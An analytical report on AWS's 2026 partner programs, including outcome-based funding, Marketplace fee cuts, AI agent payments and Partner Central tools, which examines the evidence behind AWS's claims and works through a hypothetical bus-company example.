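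AWS says the two partners can use their strings "without conflicts", but its guide does not explain how AWS credits the revenue between them. If AWS credits both in full, it may pay twice for the same $100,000. If it splits the amount, each partner's income depends on who else is working in the account. The consultancy and the provider would be wise to agree on a split in their contracts with the bus company before the handover, while both still need the company's approval.

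## Credentials and funding for business results

AWS can use attributed revenue to see how much of its cloud a customer uses, but not whether the customer is better off. On June 16, 2026, at its New York summit, AWS launched Business Value Realization (BVR), which pays partners when customers confirm that a system has helped their business. BVR covers the stage after the one covered by the FDE Competency. It consists of a "motion", AWS's word for a set way of working with customers, and the BVR Competency, a badge for partners that have shown they can do this work.

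### From a business measure to a payment

AWS's *Business Value Realization* guide describes how a partner nominates a customer in Partner Central and defines key performance indicators (KPIs) to measure whether the customer has benefited. The partner then works through a series of "pit stops", each with activities to complete and KPI thresholds to reach. An AWS Partner Success Specialist reviews the partner's submissions and gives feedback. Once the customer has shared its usage data and attested to the results, AWS pays the partner automatically, with no claim to file.

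The invented bus company loses only a few working days a year to missing parts, too few to show within months whether its agent helps. The partner suggests counting emergency orders instead. The company placed 40 a month before it started using the agent, and the two agree on a target of 25. They have to choose the baseline carefully because the door seal maker delivers late every August, so emergency orders would probably fall between August and the following February even without an agent. With five years of records, the company can compare each month with the same month in earlier years.

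According to AWS (2026), AI agents in Partner Central write weekly reports on the adoption of the deployed agent, including where users drop off. If a report shows that half the buyers still order by phone, for example, the partner could train them again. Julia Chen told ChannelE2E that missing a KPI "isn't automatically a failure; it's information", because the partner still has time to correct course. But AWS releases the money only once the customer confirms that it has hit the target.

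Chen called the customer's own voice "the most credible signal of success", and it is certainly more credible than the partner's. But the bus company loses nothing by confirming a result that AWS pays for, and the manager who signs may have chosen the system. The partner also helps set the target and gains from an easy one. AWS's specialist can object to a weak target, but the guide mentions no outside audit like the one managed service providers must pass.

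One problem with measured revenue is that a partner loses income when it cuts a customer's AWS bill. BVR might ease this problem, because AWS counts cost savings among the results that BVR partners help customers achieve. Bhargs Srivathsan, AWS's director of customer and partner success, gave a 40% cut in infrastructure costs as an example of an outcome (Haranas (2026), in *AWS Director On New Partner Funding, Customer Outcome Competency And Marketplace Storefronts*). But AWS designed the pit stops to increase adoption of its services, so it is unclear how readily it would pay a partner for reducing a customer's use of AWS services.

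### Entry terms and benefits

AWS Business Value Realization (BVR) is open to consultancies, system integrators and managed service providers in the Advanced or Premier tier that hold a competency in a qualifying field. *Accelerate customer outcomes with the AWS Business Value Realization motion* (Srivathsan, Starr and Ladiwala) tells partners to earn the BVR Competency before nominating customers. A partner therefore seems to need both competencies to get the full funding.

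The launch partners included Boston Consulting Group, Deloitte, DoiT, Quantiphi and SoftwareOne. Ruba Borno said in October that the number of partners had grown from about 12 to over a hundred and that AWS expected to add hundreds more (Haranas 2026, *AWS Giving Partners $50K, Post-Sales Support And Better Access*). At that rate, the badge will soon be less useful for distinguishing a partner from others.

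Srivathsan and colleagues write that holders receive $50,000 in market development funds "in 2026 and 2027", which could mean $50,000 each year or $50,000 in total. Chen used the same wording with ChannelE2E, and Haranas simply reports $50,000. The yearly reading is slightly more natural, but AWS's public statements don't specify which is correct. A total of $50,000 is the safer budget assumption until a partner has checked the binding terms in the Partner Central benefits guide.

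The payments for customers' results are separate from this marketing money. AWS bases them on the size of the opportunity and has not published the rates. By December, AWS listed "Outcome Realization" among its standing types of partner funding, so it evidently plans to keep paying for results.

Partners also get a toolkit with industry benchmarks, models for building a business case, and templates for planning and calculating value. The toolkit includes KPI dashboards, according to Channel Dive. AWS adds workshops, adoption guides, online courses on change management, and priority placement in the directory customers use to find partners. Its Partner Success Specialists help partners set up a customer success practice, a team that helps customers get value from their purchases after launch.

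The toolkit may add little to what a large consultancy already has, but a regional firm that has never written a business case for a chief financial officer could find it more useful than the marketing money.

### The pilot projects

Srivathsan and colleagues describe three pilots. A fourth, at the Brazilian rewards company Livelo, appears in Haranas (2026), in *AWS Summit NYC*.

| Customer and partner | Reported result | Missing from the announcement |
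|---|---|---|
| Tower Insurance, Deloitte | Call handling time improved 26%; email handling 18% faster; 8,200 staff hours freed | Handling times before and after; period for the hours; cost |
| United Express, Caylent | Average time to detect and resolve faults improved 90%; 336 hours of log analysis saved a month | Number and length of faults before; effect on flights; cost |
| Promptly, DoiT | Amazon Q Developer accounts for 30% to 40% of code written; development 25% faster | How DoiT measured speed; any result for patients; cost |
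| Livelo, Compass UOL | Engineering productivity up 30% to 50%; 300% return; $2.95 million in projected value over five years | Cost; assumptions behind the projection |

None of the announcements includes a comparison group, such as a second call center that worked without the new system over the same months. This matters most for Tower, a New Zealand insurer, because Channel Dive reports that Deloitte's work followed an extreme weather event. Calls about flooded houses and damaged roofs probably take longer than questions about a car policy. If Deloitte measured the baseline while those calls were coming in, handling time would have fallen even without the new system as the claims cleared. A fair comparison would use calls of the same kind from before and after the launch.

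Tower's case is still the best match for the process AWS describes. Deloitte's Nishita Henry told Haranas that the two companies measured success by call handling time, planned the change for staff alongside the technical work, and had Tower attest to the 26% figure directly. The system went from pilot to production in ten weeks. If Tower saved the 8,200 hours in one year, they equal between four and five full-time jobs. But shorter calls help an insurer only if customers don't have to call back, and the announcement includes no figure for repeat calls.

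At United Express, United Airlines' regional brand, Caylent built agents to monitor the system that calculates aircraft weight and balance. The 336 hours saved each month equal about two full-time jobs, so this saving is the easiest to price. The 90% cut in fault duration is harder to interpret, since shortening a fault from ten hours to one could save a day's flights but shortening it from ten minutes to one might save none, and the benefit therefore depends on how long faults lasted before.

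Promptly's figures are the weakest evidence of business value. The share of code that comes from an AI tool measures how much developers use the tool, not what the company gains. DoiT also combined Promptly's scattered data and built AI services for patients and staff. Promptly's chief executive, Anish Kapur, said people in any department can now get information quickly, but AWS gives no figures for this part of the work.

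Only Livelo's case includes a figure for return on investment. If the $2.95 million is the total benefit, a 300% return implies a cost of about $740,000. If it is the benefit after costs, the project cost about $980,000. Either way, most of the value is still to come, and developers' productivity is hard to project over five years when coding tools change every few months.

AWS chose all four cases for publicity and has not said how many pilots it ran or how many missed their targets, so the cases don't show what a typical BVR customer can expect. They do show that some partners can agree on a measure with a customer and report results against it, which never happens in many technology projects.

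### How partners see payment for results

Justin Copie of Innovative Solutions told Haranas that AWS is "kind of requiring you to prove" that customers get value from the technology. He said his firm already does this but doubted that every business does. He suggested that AWS wants this proof because customers who see value will "keep buying".

Deloitte's Chris Jangareddy told Channel Dive that AI programs across industries are stalling because boards and finance chiefs want to see returns, and that consultancies can't keep selling people by the hour. He values BVR for giving Deloitte "shared accountability" with its customers. Dao Jensen, president of Compass UOL, told Haranas that BVR adds the proof large companies now want before they expand their AI projects. Deloitte and Compass UOL both took part in the pilots, so they had AWS's help from the start.

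Under BVR, AWS pays for results, and the customer may still pay the partner a fixed fee. Copie expects customers to start paying for results too. He described a deal in which his firm would take a percentage of the customer's savings instead of a fixed upfront fee.

Being paid only by results can be risky for a partner, even when the project is a very good investment for the customer. In the bus company's case, if each emergency order costs an extra $1,500, cutting them from 40 to 25 a month saves $22,500 a month. At the $240,000 that the partner would charge for its engineers' time, the company recovers its money in under 11 months. If the partner instead takes 20% of the savings, it receives $4,500 a month and needs 40 months to cover its own costs of $180,000.

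Most partners would therefore need a fixed fee that covers their costs and a bonus for results. AWS's outcome funding could serve as the bonus, which would let a partner practice measuring results without much risk. Having the customer pay for results would also improve the evidence, because a bus company that owes money for every order avoided will check the count much more carefully than one that only signs a form for AWS.

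### AWS's 2026 study of customer success

To persuade partners to invest in this work, AWS cites a market study that it carried out itself. Channel Dive reports that AWS surveyed 292 decision makers at consulting partners, as well as 35 leaders at partners and customers. Srivathsan and colleagues give the main results:

- Partners earned $3.50 in gross profit over five years for each dollar they invested in customer success.
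- 79% broke even within two years.
- The return rose from $2.70 at the least mature partners to $3.90 at the most mature.
- Over three years, the most mature partners saw revenue growth of 10% to 11%, and their margins rose by six to seven percentage points.

A consultancy that spent $200,000 on a customer success team would earn $700,000 in gross profit at the average rate. If the money came in evenly, the firm would break even after about 17 months, which is consistent with 79% of firms breaking even within two years. But gross profit leaves out overheads such as rent and administration.

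Srivathsan and colleagues report a "clear correlation" between maturity and financial performance, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. Customer success teams may produce the profits, or firms with healthy profits may be able to afford such teams while struggling firms assign everyone to work they can bill immediately. Size could also explain some of the pattern, since a consultancy with large, long-standing customers has more reason to employ a customer success team and would probably earn good margins without one. The figures also depend on how well partners can separate customer success profits from profits on everything else they sell to the same customer.

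AWS admits partners to BVR at different times and measures their attributed revenue every month, so it could find out more by comparing firms that joined in June with similar firms that joined a year later. Attributed revenue is not profit, but a clear difference between the two groups would be better evidence than a survey.

Two other findings have less evidence behind them than they appear to. AWS says that 80% of the customers interviewed are moving toward paying by outcome. If those customers were among the 35 leaders, there were fewer than 35 of them, and 80% of 20 customers, for example, would be 16 people. IDC's research suggests a less dramatic shift in the same direction. AWS cited it in 2025 as showing that outcome-based pricing had doubled from 18% to 36%.

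AWS says customers pay "up to a 20% premium" for partners with proven skills in this work. Since 20% is the maximum, the average could be much lower. Srivathsan told Haranas that customers are "willing to pay" the premium, which is a weaker claim than saying they do pay it.

### The $7.13 figure

AWS advertises to partners a figure of $7.13 in revenue per dollar of sales, which comes from a 2025 study by the research firm Omdia. Bains explains in *Maximizing Value Through the AWS Partner Network* that the figure applies only to the top group. Omdia's *Partner Ecosystem Multiplier* (2026), the edition for Asia-Pacific and Japan, carries a notice that it is commissioned research.

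| Omdia's group | Services revenue per $1 of AWS sold |
|---|---|
| Focused: few services, mostly small customers | $1.26 |
| Multi-category: has begun to diversify | $3.26 |
| Progressive: strong in several kinds of service | $5.78 |
| Expert: services from first advice to daily operation | $7.13 |

The study suggests that on $100,000 of AWS sales, a Focused partner would earn $126,000 in services revenue and an Expert partner $713,000. A small provider that relies on the headline could therefore overestimate its services revenue by a factor of more than five.

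SmarterMSP reports that Omdia surveyed 35 AWS partners. AWS says that Experts make up 31% of its partner base, but the percentage probably describes the sample, since 11 of 35 firms is 31%. Applied to all 140,000 AWS partners, it would mean more than 43,000 Experts, which is hard to believe when only 360 partners had the AI Competency at the end of 2025. The $7.13 figure may therefore be based on about 11 firms.

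The multiplier also measures opportunity. In the 2022 predecessor, Canalys explained that it reflects revenue partners can capture, "as opposed to margins or profitability". SmarterMSP advises partners to weigh the cost of gaining and keeping the expertise that the higher groups require.

Bains encourages partners to move up the groups by adding services, but cause and effect are unclear here too. The Experts may earn more because they have large customers that buy many services. A 12-person firm would not gain those customers by adding an advisory practice.

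The study gives some support to the idea behind BVR. SmarterMSP reports that 61% of partners' revenue opportunity comes after the customer first buys an AWS service, and Omdia's regional edition puts 60% of the total in the second and third years. But this later work includes running and improving systems as well as helping people use them. AWS lists building as the largest source of revenue, at 26.9%, followed by design at 18.1% and management at 17.8%, so adoption, the stage closest to BVR, must bring in less than 17.8%.

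### GEAR and governance for agents

Customers can't get business results from an agent that their security department won't allow to run. AWS uses GEAR (Governance Enabling Agentic Readiness) to identify partners that can set up the necessary controls. These partners have what AWS calls governance accelerators, which are typically ready-made policies, software and methods. AWS says the accelerators cut setup from months to weeks and help customers move pilots into production.

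AWS's description of a product from Saviynt, an identity software company, lists three basic governance questions that a security team should be able to answer: which agents exist, who owns them and what they can access. A partner could bring the bus company a register of agents, a standard form for approving new ones and a set of spending limits, all from an earlier customer. The bus company would need to adapt these to its own rules but would not have to write everything from scratch.

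AWS's summary of GEAR stresses speed and measurable results but lists no technical checks and mentions no cash or marketing funds. The clearest benefit to a partner is that AWS points it out to customers who need this work. An earlier AWS initiative for data and AI governance offered more practical help. *Energize and Amplify* (V, Freitas and Sharma) describes a simplified framework that partners can use to build services for customers, along with training and updates on new AWS technology. GEAR may build on that initiative, though AWS's summary does not connect the two.

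GEAR also overlaps with BVR. Borno told Haranas that BVR includes governance methods and tools, such as AgentCore, which can apply a company's policies to all its agents. A partner could use GEAR to win work setting up controls, and BVR to get paid when the agents produce results.

Fast setup is valuable, but it is poor evidence that the controls work. A partner could install a full set of policies in two weeks and still leave the bus company's agent able to split a $6,000 order into four smaller ones, each under its $2,000 limit. Before relying on the GEAR label, the company should ask the partner to test whether the agent can split an order this way.

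## Selling services and agents through AWS Marketplace

A consultancy that sells a project through AWS Marketplace pays AWS a listing fee, which is a percentage of the contract's value before tax. AWS cut this fee twice in 2026, then at re:Invent opened Marketplace to new buyers, including AI agents and companies with no AWS account.

### The fee on services

On June 16, AWS (2026) lowered the fee on professional services, such as consulting and installation, from 2.5% to 0.5%. The new rate applies only to private offers, which are sales on terms negotiated with one customer, made after the change. When AWS (2024) reduced the fees on software, it left services at 2.5%, so for almost two and a half years a consultancy paid a higher rate on a $1 million contract than a software company did.

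On a $1 million project, the fee falls from $25,000 to $5,000. Assuming the consultancy has a 10% margin before the fee, the $20,000 saving equals a fifth of its $100,000 profit. For a software company with a 70% margin, the same saving would be less than 3% of profit.

Val Henderson of Caylent made the same comparison: "We're not a software company operating at software margin" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In ‘Game-Changer’ Channel Move*). Henderson said the fee cut had "totally changed" how willing Caylent and similar firms are to sell through Marketplace. Jay Modh of Intuitive.AI, which has only a handful of listings but is preparing dozens more, called the cut "one of the best things AWS could have done". Neither gave sales figures.

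Modh expects AWS to gain too, mainly because customers will use more of its cloud. The hypothetical bus company shows why he may be right. The fee on its $240,000 project drops from $6,000 to $1,200, so AWS gives up $4,800. AWS earns about $5,000 a month after expenses from the agent's usage. If the lower fee helps bring about one project that would not have happened otherwise, AWS recovers the $4,800 within a month.

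AWS explains the lower fee differently. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs Marketplace, told CRN Australia that AWS had made the store more valuable to services firms and that the lower fee "ensures the economics match" (*AWS marketplace slashes listing fee for professional services*). Modh's explanation is more convincing, because a store that has become more valuable would normally charge more.

On September 1, AWS (2026) removed the fee for services sold in a multi-product solution, a bundle that combines products and services in one purchase. Ruba Borno told Haranas that customers now often need a data product, a software product and a consultancy to get the result they want. The bundle must include at least one product that isn't a service, and AWS's fee rules require only that its price be above zero. A consultancy could therefore add a $1,000 software subscription to a $1 million project, pay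 a software fee of about $30 and avoid the $5,000 services fee. AWS checks the bundle each time it issues a fee invoice. If the customer has canceled the software, the services no longer qualify, but an expired subscription still counts.

Since late 2025, AWS has also let services firms bill through Marketplace as they deliver the work, up to a cap in the contract (AWS, 2025). That suits projects with an uncertain scope, like connecting the bus company's old purchasing system. Henderson said Caylent is moving toward fixed fees for fixed outcomes, which are easier to sell on Marketplace than hourly work.

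One obstacle to selling services on AWS Marketplace is that they do not count toward a customer's spending commitment to AWS, according to *AWS Marketplace private offers FAQs*, a guide from Tackle, which helps software companies sell there. Software can count, so a customer that is short of its target has a reason to buy software on Marketplace that does not apply to a consulting project.

Borno said over 99% of AWS's top customers buy through Marketplace. Only "hundreds" of AWS's more than 140,000 partners sell services there. Thirteen partners have each sold more than $1 billion in total, including the software companies Salesforce, Databricks and CrowdStrike. Another is Presidio, a technology reseller and services provider, which had passed that mark by the end of 2025, according to CRN's *AWS Marketplace ‘Is The Wave Of The Future’* (2025). Presidio's Mark Grigoletto said customers of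 every size were starting to see the value of buying through Marketplace.

### How an AI agent buys a product

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AWS launched payments by AI agents as a preview in May 2026 and made them generally available in August. The payments use x402, an open standard named after code 402 in HTTP, the system browsers and servers use to exchange messages. A server sends this code when payment is required.

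Agents need their own payment method because many of their purchases cost less than a dollar, sometimes a fraction of a cent, and a card company's minimum fee could exceed the price. The first version of AWS's payment service, described in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, therefore pays from a digital wallet supplied by Coinbase or by Stripe's subsidiary Privy. The wallet holds stablecoins, digital money designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Many finance departments would probably rather not manage such a wallet. At re:Invent, AWS connected the service to Marketplace so that agents can charge purchases to the customer's AWS bill, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout*.

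Suppose the bus company's ordering agent wants forecasts of delays at a port, and a data company sells them for 20 cents each.

1. **The seller prepares the product.** The data company registers with Marketplace and goes through the same review as any other seller. It then adds AWS's x402 software kit to its product so that agents can pay for it.
2. **The developer connects the agent.** The bus company's developer sets up one connector in AgentCore Gateway, which lets the agent search Marketplace, and another in AgentCore payments, which lets it pay.
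3. **The company sets limits.** It gives the agent a budget and decides which purchases need a person's approval. AgentCore can also limit the total for one session and end the session at a set time.
4. **The agent asks for the forecast.** The seller's server answers with code 402 and a request for payment.
5. **The agent pays.** If the budget allows it, AgentCore authorizes the payment and produces a cryptographic proof. The agent sends the proof to the seller and receives the forecast.
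6. **The charge reaches the AWS bill.** The bus company's finance team sees it there and can apply the budgets and controls it already uses for AWS.

AWS documented the exchange in steps 4 and 5 for wallets, and purchases charged to the AWS bill presumably work similarly.

With a session limit of $20, the agent could buy 100 forecasts before AgentCore refused the next payment. The limit caps the loss, but the agent could still spend all $20 buying the same forecast repeatedly. The company's developers would have to catch that in testing or in the payment records.

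In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, Shao (2026) reports a larger example from Yanchyshyn. A product manager asks an agent to build a website that needs a sign-in service from a company such as Okta. Until now, the agent might have had to wait for somebody to approve the purchase. Yanchyshyn thinks it should be able to start a free trial, or perhaps pay for a month, and build a working prototype. The manager may not know which service to choose anyway. He said each company is responsible for deciding how much its agents can buy.

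Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, which helps companies prove they meet security standards, expects agents to take over many small purchases completely, but he told Shao that for deals of $1 million or more, "you're always going to have a human in the loop."

Agents can buy only products whose sellers have added the software kit, and neither Haranas nor Shao reports how many sellers have done so. In an interview series that SiliconANGLE produces with AWS, Yanchyshyn said "we're getting pretty close to a world where agents are starting to make purchases" (Albertson, 2026, *Software growth*). Agents have therefore probably made few purchases so far.

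Sellers also face several competing standards. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* describes one from Google, which uses a signed "mandate" to prove what the user told the agent to do, and one from Visa, which helps merchants recognize approved agents. Stripe has another, the Machine Payments Protocol, which AgentCore also supports, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Google's mandate could matter in a dispute. AgentCore's logs show the bus company what its agent paid for, but the company may also need to show that nobody had asked the agent to buy it.

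### Agent Mode and the person who confirms

Agent Mode, a separate feature launched at re:Invent 2025, is a chat assistant for buyers inside Marketplace. A buyer describes a need or uploads a requirements document, and Agent Mode asks questions, recommends products and compares them side by side. It can also write a purchasing proposal for the buyer's colleagues to approve, according to AWS (2025).

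In 2026, AWS added a checkout assistant. Julia Chen told Haranas that the checkout includes "a human confirmation", although she also described the result as "agentic payments, agentic procurement", which sounds like the port forecast purchase. The table compares the assistant with an agent's own purchases and with express checkout, which also launched at re:Invent.

| Way of buying | Who approves the purchase | How the customer pays | What is available |
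|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent through AgentCore | The customer's rules, set in advance; a person if the rules require it | AWS bill | Products with the x402 software kit |
| Agent Mode | A person, during the chat | Normally the AWS bill | Software, services, agents, data and bundles |
| Express checkout | A person, subject to any buying policy | Credit card | Selected software, for US customers |

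Agent Mode can now also prepare a deployment plan and set up a product in the buyer's AWS environment. Another addition is meant to shorten the buyer's security review of the seller, which Chen said typically takes eight to ten weeks. A shorter review could save more time than a faster checkout. Shao reports that when the software review site G2 surveyed business software buyers in June 2026, 39% said that, once they had picked a product, nothing held up the purchase more than the security review.

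To speed up these reviews, AWS has brought in Vanta and Drata, which both help companies collect and share security evidence. Drata's chief executive, Adam Markowitz, told Shao that one review can involve 50 to 60 requirements. An agent can check each requirement against the seller's documents and quote the passage it relied on, so a reviewer can verify the answer. Markowitz, whose company sells the product, said this takes minutes instead of weeks. A careful reviewer will need longer than that to check 60 quotations, but the agent could still save a lot of time.

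The same problem limits purchases by agents. The bus company may let its agent spend $500 on a new tool, but its security staff still have to decide whether to give the tool access to the company's supplier contracts.

### Express checkout and data as a service

With express checkout, a customer needs only a credit card and either an email address or a social media login. Chen said that the people who approve software purchases, such as finance controllers and legal reviewers, usually have no AWS account and have to wait for the IT department. Without an account, they can now also set the buying policies that determine which purchases need review.

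Chen's examples of buyers were small businesses: a restaurant that needs scheduling software and a marketing agency that needs design tools. AWS earns little in fees from such sales, since its standard 3% fee for online software is $18 on a $600 subscription. AWS probably cares more about reaching companies it has never dealt with. "It certainly will allow us to reach a lot more customers," Chen said.

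Data-as-a-Service is a new product type for datasets and licensed content. A company that wants outside data usually has to add each provider as a supplier and negotiate a separate contract. Marketplace now handles the purchase, checks that the customer is entitled to the data, measures use and sends the bill, Chen told Haranas. The seller keeps the data on its own systems and can deliver it through an API, Amazon's S3 storage service, a website or a live feed. Customers can pay for what they use.

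Shao reports that AWS added the category partly because agents use more and more outside data. An agent that assesses startups for an investor, for example, could pull funding records from the business database Crunchbase. Consultancies could sell data too. The partner that built the bus company's agent might have reliable delivery statistics for common parts, though it would need permission from any customer whose records it used.

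### How Agent Mode chooses partners

AWS expected about 50 partners when it opened a Marketplace section for AI agents and tools in July 2025, but 900 took part at launch. Albertson writes that the section had passed 3,400 listings by July 2026. Bhargs Srivathsan of AWS had told Haranas in June that there were "nearly 4,000" agent listings, so the two counts may cover slightly different things. Both count products offered for sale, some of which may have no buyers.

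Few customers will read through thousands of listings, so partners depend heavily on what Agent Mode recommends. AWS has only partly explained how Agent Mode chooses its recommendations. It asks the buyer questions and draws on what Haranas calls "a broad set of AWS Marketplace signals". When the buyer signs in, it can also use "relevant AWS account context", according to AWS's description of Marketplace's features.

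Mona Chadha of AWS told Haranas and Millward that Marketplace buyers answer questions about whether they want a partner, what their budget is and which AWS services their company already uses. The last answer can lead directly to a recommendation, she said: "Oh, you already use this. Then this is the right partner." A partner that specializes in one AWS service may therefore do well with customers of that service, but Chadha said it will not appear at all unless it creates a listing.

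Buyers can also search Marketplace from their own AI assistant through an MCP server. AWS's guide to the server lists reviews, prices, customer sentiment and rankings among the information an assistant can retrieve. A customer's assistant may take these into account, but the list doesn't show how AWS calculates the rankings or how much weight they carry in Agent Mode.

At re:Invent, AWS introduced "perspectives," in which a partner explains how another company's product works for a particular industry or use. Agent Mode shows the perspective with the product, backed by the partner's customer case studies and AWS specializations. For example, a consultancy that has connected a warehouse system at three manufacturers could write a perspective on using that system in factories, and a buyer might see it while comparing warehouse software.

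This makes competencies more valuable, since a badge now supports a partner's advice while a customer is choosing. But if ten consultancies write about the same warehouse system, AWS has not said how it will decide which to show first. Ranking by reviews and past sales would favor firms that already sell a lot on Marketplace. A small specialist would do better if AWS gave more weight to experience in the customer's industry.

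### What happens to resellers

A software reseller traditionally introduces a customer to a product, negotiates the price and handles the contract. On Marketplace, a software company can authorize a reseller to sell its product at a price, contract length and legal terms that the reseller sets, according to CRN's *AWS Marketplace Allows Third-Party Services Resale* (2024). The new launches let customers find, compare and pay for products without a reseller's help.

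Joshua Bushman of WWT told Haranas that express checkout is "probably going to be huge" among small and medium-sized businesses. Many of them want a product from a company such as Cisco or Palo Alto Networks but have no AWS account and no relationship with the maker. Bushman expects smaller software companies in particular to find new customers.

He is probably right about the software companies. But local resellers make their living by introducing small businesses to software makers they don't know. A firm of WWT's size has much less to fear than a local reseller does from a restaurant buying software with a credit card.

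Software companies keep less money when they sell through resellers, which puts pressure on resellers. Suppose a company sells a $100,000 subscription directly through a Marketplace private offer. AWS takes 3%, which leaves $97,000. If the company sells through a reseller instead, it might charge the reseller $90,000. AWS takes 3.5% of that, or $3,150, which leaves $86,850. The company is $10,150 worse off, almost entirely because of the reseller's discount. The discount is worth giving if the reseller found the customer, but hard to justify if the customer found the product through Agent Mode.

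Neither Haranas nor Shao quotes anyone who objects on behalf of resellers. The analyst firm Techaisle comes closest to dissent in questioning how much AWS can change. It writes that Marketplace "has never originated demand in the smaller segments", so small businesses have used it to complete purchases they had already decided on elsewhere. If that remains true, they will still need someone to suggest the product, and resellers will keep that role. If Agent Mode begins to create demand, Techaisle expects "different consequences for everyone downstream".

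AWS responds that its recommendations will lead buyers to partners. Chadha's question, "Do you want a partner?", and the perspectives both support this, but they mostly help partners that provide services. The bus company might well want a partner when choosing a warehouse system that someone has to install, but a restaurant looking for a $50-a-month scheduling app probably won't.

The risk to a reseller therefore depends on what it sells. A reseller that earns 8% on 200 subscriptions at $3,000 a year each makes $48,000 a year, but Fitzgerald expects agents to take over small, routine purchases like these. Large contracts are safer because people will still negotiate them, and Presidio's billion dollars in sales suggests that a strong reseller can do very well on Marketplace.

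Resellers can also set up their own branded shops through Marketplace Storefronts, which AWS launched in June 2026. Each partner offers a selection of products and bundles, and sales go through its existing Marketplace account. This should help a reseller keep customers who already trust its choices, since they can shop from its selection instead of the full catalogue. It does little to attract new customers who start in Agent Mode, or agents that search Marketplace directly.

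A reseller that handles a customer's AWS bill should also find out which invoice will include purchases made by the customer's agents. If it is the invoice AWS sends to the reseller, the reseller could owe AWS for software it did not sell and earned nothing on.

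## Partner Central tools, migration funding and security reviews

Most consultancies need to look for buyers themselves as well as attract them through a Marketplace listing. During 2026, AWS used Partner Central to automate much of the work of finding buyers, along with the marketing and funding paperwork for each sale. AWS also runs two programs that can give a partner its first project with a customer. One helps pay to move the customer's systems to AWS, and the other offers a free security review.

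### Matching a partner's customer list with AWS records

Partners have traditionally used spreadsheets to compare their target customers with AWS's. With Account Mapping and Planning, a partner uploads its list as a file or sends it from its sales software, and AWS matches the names automatically, Haranas reports.

Suppose the partner that built the invented bus company's agent wants to work for more manufacturers and uploads 500 company names. For each match, the partner can learn how likely the company is to buy through Marketplace, how likely it is to buy a particular kind of product, and whether it qualifies for programs such as Greenfield, which is for customers new to AWS.

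AWS's *Enriching leads*, a guide to the similar tool that AWS launched in June, describes the results in more detail. AWS rates a company's likelihood of buying through Marketplace as high, medium or low. It then advises the partner to call the company now, send it marketing material or give it low priority, and states its confidence in that advice. The guide doesn't explain which data AWS uses for the scores. Landon Meserve of the partner Basis says in a testimonial for AWS that the scores draw on "the same signals AWS sellers use".

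Since July, AWS has also written call scripts and emails for these leads, adapted to the customer's industry and the partner's products, according to AWS (2026). This saves preparation time, but rival consultancies can use the same tool. If five of them upload the same manufacturer as a lead, it may get calls from all five in one week.

### What AWS learns from the list

Julia Chen's promise of privacy covers names that AWS doesn't recognize. Chen compared the tool to a "clean room", a system in which two companies compare records without showing each other the ones that don't match. AWS's software still has to read every name to find matches, so the promise presumably means that AWS doesn't keep the unmatched names or show them to its staff.

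The assurance doesn't cover matched names, from which AWS can learn which companies a partner is pursuing. AWS has not said publicly whether its salespeople or deployment engineers can see this information. A consultancy that competes with AWS's engineers has some reason to care, because the large companies both want as clients are very likely to be in AWS's records.

The risk is limited because AWS already knows these companies and learns only that the partner is interested in them. The partner reveals much more when it registers a deal. But a partner about to sign a contract with a large manufacturer gains little by uploading the manufacturer's name.

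### Caylent's trial

Caylent tested the matching on its own prospects. Ann Carpenter, its chief marketing officer, told Haranas that in under five minutes the firm got product scores for 72% of its leads and program eligibility for 26%. A list that detailed used to take two weeks.

At the same rates, the bus company's partner would get scores for 360 of its 500 manufacturers and eligibility for 130. It would have to research the 140 manufacturers that AWS didn't score. The 26% could mean either that a quarter of the leads qualified for a program or that AWS had an eligibility answer for only a quarter.

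The trial is good evidence that the tool is fast and that AWS has data on most of the companies Caylent wants to reach. Other firms may get fewer scores. Caylent is an established AWS consultancy, so AWS probably already knows many of its prospects, but a regional provider might upload a list of dental practices that AWS has never dealt with.

The comparison with two weeks is also imprecise. Carpenter said Caylent can't get this information from its current prospecting tools, so the old lists must have contained different information. Two weeks may have been the wait for a list rather than the hours of work needed to make it.

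Above all, the trial doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. Caylent could test this by calling companies with high and low scores and comparing how many in each group buy. It would have to hide the scores from its salespeople, because people tend to try harder with a lead that looks promising.

### Demand Center and the wider marketing funds

Demand Center replaces an older tool called Marketing Central and adds a way to manage market development funds. A partner draws up a joint marketing plan with AWS, requests money, creates a campaign and tracks the resulting leads through to sales. AI generates the emails, social media posts and banners. AWS says a campaign takes under ten minutes to create and launch. Carpenter says it takes one marketer under 25 minutes, whereas it used to take four people a week.

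Chen told Haranas that Demand Center can also write a case study in under ten minutes, something partners sometimes hired an agency to do. Case studies matter more now that Agent Mode uses them to support a partner's advice to buyers. The text still has to meet the content rules AWS added to its partner guide on October 31, and a customer such as the bus company will probably want its own lawyers to read anything that names it.

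As more partners produce campaigns this quickly, customers will probably receive more of them and find each one easier to ignore. A partner with an unusual result to report should benefit more from the tool than one that sends AWS's ready-made messages.

AWS also opened its marketing funds to more partners at re:Invent, but it has not published which partners newly qualify or how much they can receive. AWS says every partner can use Demand Center "whatever their size or stage", but that refers to access to the tool, not the funds. The page mentions the funds "available to you", so the amount evidently still depends on the partner.

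Some terms from before the conference are public. AWS says software companies that joined its ISV Accelerate co-selling program after January 1, 2026 can get up to $25,000 once they set up revenue measurement and meet co-selling requirements. Startups in another program get marketing money loaded in advance into what AWS calls a wallet. AWS's *2026 Global Partner Marketing Programs Catalog* (2026) offers "co-funding" for its ready-made campaigns, so partners should expect to pay part of the cost.

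### Agents that update deals and request funding

AWS says partners brought it millions of possible deals in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before. Matt Yanchyshyn said in Channel Insider's *AWS Brings AI Sales Agents to Partner Central* (2026) that most of the records lacked critical information and that AWS staff spent hours asking for it. AWS released the agents in March to fix this.

A salesperson can upload notes or a transcript from a customer meeting, and an agent updates the deal's record. The agent can check whether the deal qualifies for funding and draft the request, which the partner reviews before submitting. Since May, partners have also been able to register a new deal by describing it in a chat instead of filling out a long form, according to AWS (2026).

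Justin Copie of Innovative Solutions said in CRN's *AWS Launches AI Agents On Partner Central To Simplify Funding* that funding is now "part of how deals get closed" and no longer has to wait until afterward. This timing matters to a customer who can't approve a project without knowing how much AWS will contribute. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports in a testimonial for AWS that the Partner Central agents handle about 90% of its routine partner work, while its staff still decide what goes to the customer.

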